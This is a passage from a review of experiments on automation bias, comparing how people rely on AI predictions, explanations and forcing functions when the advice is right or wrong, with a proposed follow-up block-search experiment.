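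In the used-car experiment with GPT-5.1, by contrast, people who saw separate verdicts and explanations did somewhat worse when the advice was wrong than people who saw only the overall verdict. Neither result on wrong advice is strong, and together they do not consistently indicate that adding a language model's reasoning makes its errors more harmful.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen compared showing people an algorithm's prediction with filling it in as their starting answer. Like the pre-filled mammography report, the pre-filled answer adds automation without adding information. But the predictions were estimates of risk, so calculating how much wrong advice reduced performance would require a rule for which estimates count as wrong.

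In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), 220 people estimated the risk posed by 50 criminal defendants, and after each estimate they saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. Other groups got no advice, or got it only on some cases. The experiment was about when to give advice, and it again used estimates of risk, so it could not test whether wrong advice causes a larger fall in performance at higher automation either.

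"Cognitive forcing functions" are features that make people think before they accept advice, such as requiring them to decide first or delaying the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these features reduced overreliance on AI compared with showing explanations alone. But people tended to perform better with the systems they liked and trusted less. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the features may do least for people who tend to accept advice without much thought.

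If forcing makes people follow advice less often in general, they will also reject more correct advice. Faas and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Triparna de Vreede and her coauthors in which some people chose case by case whether to reveal the AI's advice, while others always saw it. Those who always saw it felt less autonomous but performed better. Faas and colleagues suspect they performed better because the advice was mostly accurate and the people who had to ask for it used it less.

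The 2026 project on calibrated reliance included a smaller experiment in which all 27 students first answered visual puzzles alone. They then saw the AI's prediction, followed by either a language model's explanation or a heatmap, and could change their answer after each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation or heatmap.

The researchers looked separately at 206 occasions on which a student's first answer had differed from the AI's:

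| | After prediction | After explanation or heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Fall (calculated) | 31.1 points | 28.3 points |

Adding the explanation or heatmap did not increase the fall in performance, though it made students more confident. The sample was small, and students may have been reluctant to change their minds a second time. Because every student answered before seeing the prediction, the experiment doesn't show whether answering first made the prediction less harmful.

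*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how people from the United States Military Academy and the general public used a decision aid. People followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Because the study used only one form of advice, it could not test whether wrong advice causes a larger fall in performance at higher automation, but its results show that an aid can also fail because people ignore it.

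### Task difficulty and ease of checking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The task's difficulty and how easily people can check the advice could explain much of the variation in these experiments, even if the level of automation had no effect.

The difficulty of the problems matters because people follow advice more when they are unsure. In the small puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. If one form of advice comes with harder problems, people will probably follow it more, whatever its degree of automation. This is a concern for the larger visual-puzzle experiment, where each group had its own set of problems. It is less of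 a concern for the LSAT experiment and for the arrow and icon, where the problems did not differ systematically between forms.

An explanation based on how easily people can check the advice fits more of the results. A student can compare a written argument with the text of an LSAT question line by line, but has to translate a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes. Recovery with the model's explanation was 47.5% on the LSAT and 16.2% on the visual puzzles. Part of that gap arises because someone who rejects the AI's answer has three others to choose from on the LSAT and seven on the visual puzzles. The models and their explanations also differed between the two tasks.

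Adding another group to the block search could separate the effect of checking from the effect of automation. This group would see the arrow and the icon together, so the aid would point at an object and keep the picture of the target in view. The combined aid would be more automated than either cue alone, even under the stage-by-stage test. If the group's accuracy with a wrong arrow were near the icon's 43% rather than the arrow's 13%, the missing picture would explain most of the arrow's extra harm. If accuracy stayed near 13%, the extra harm would come from pointing at an object.
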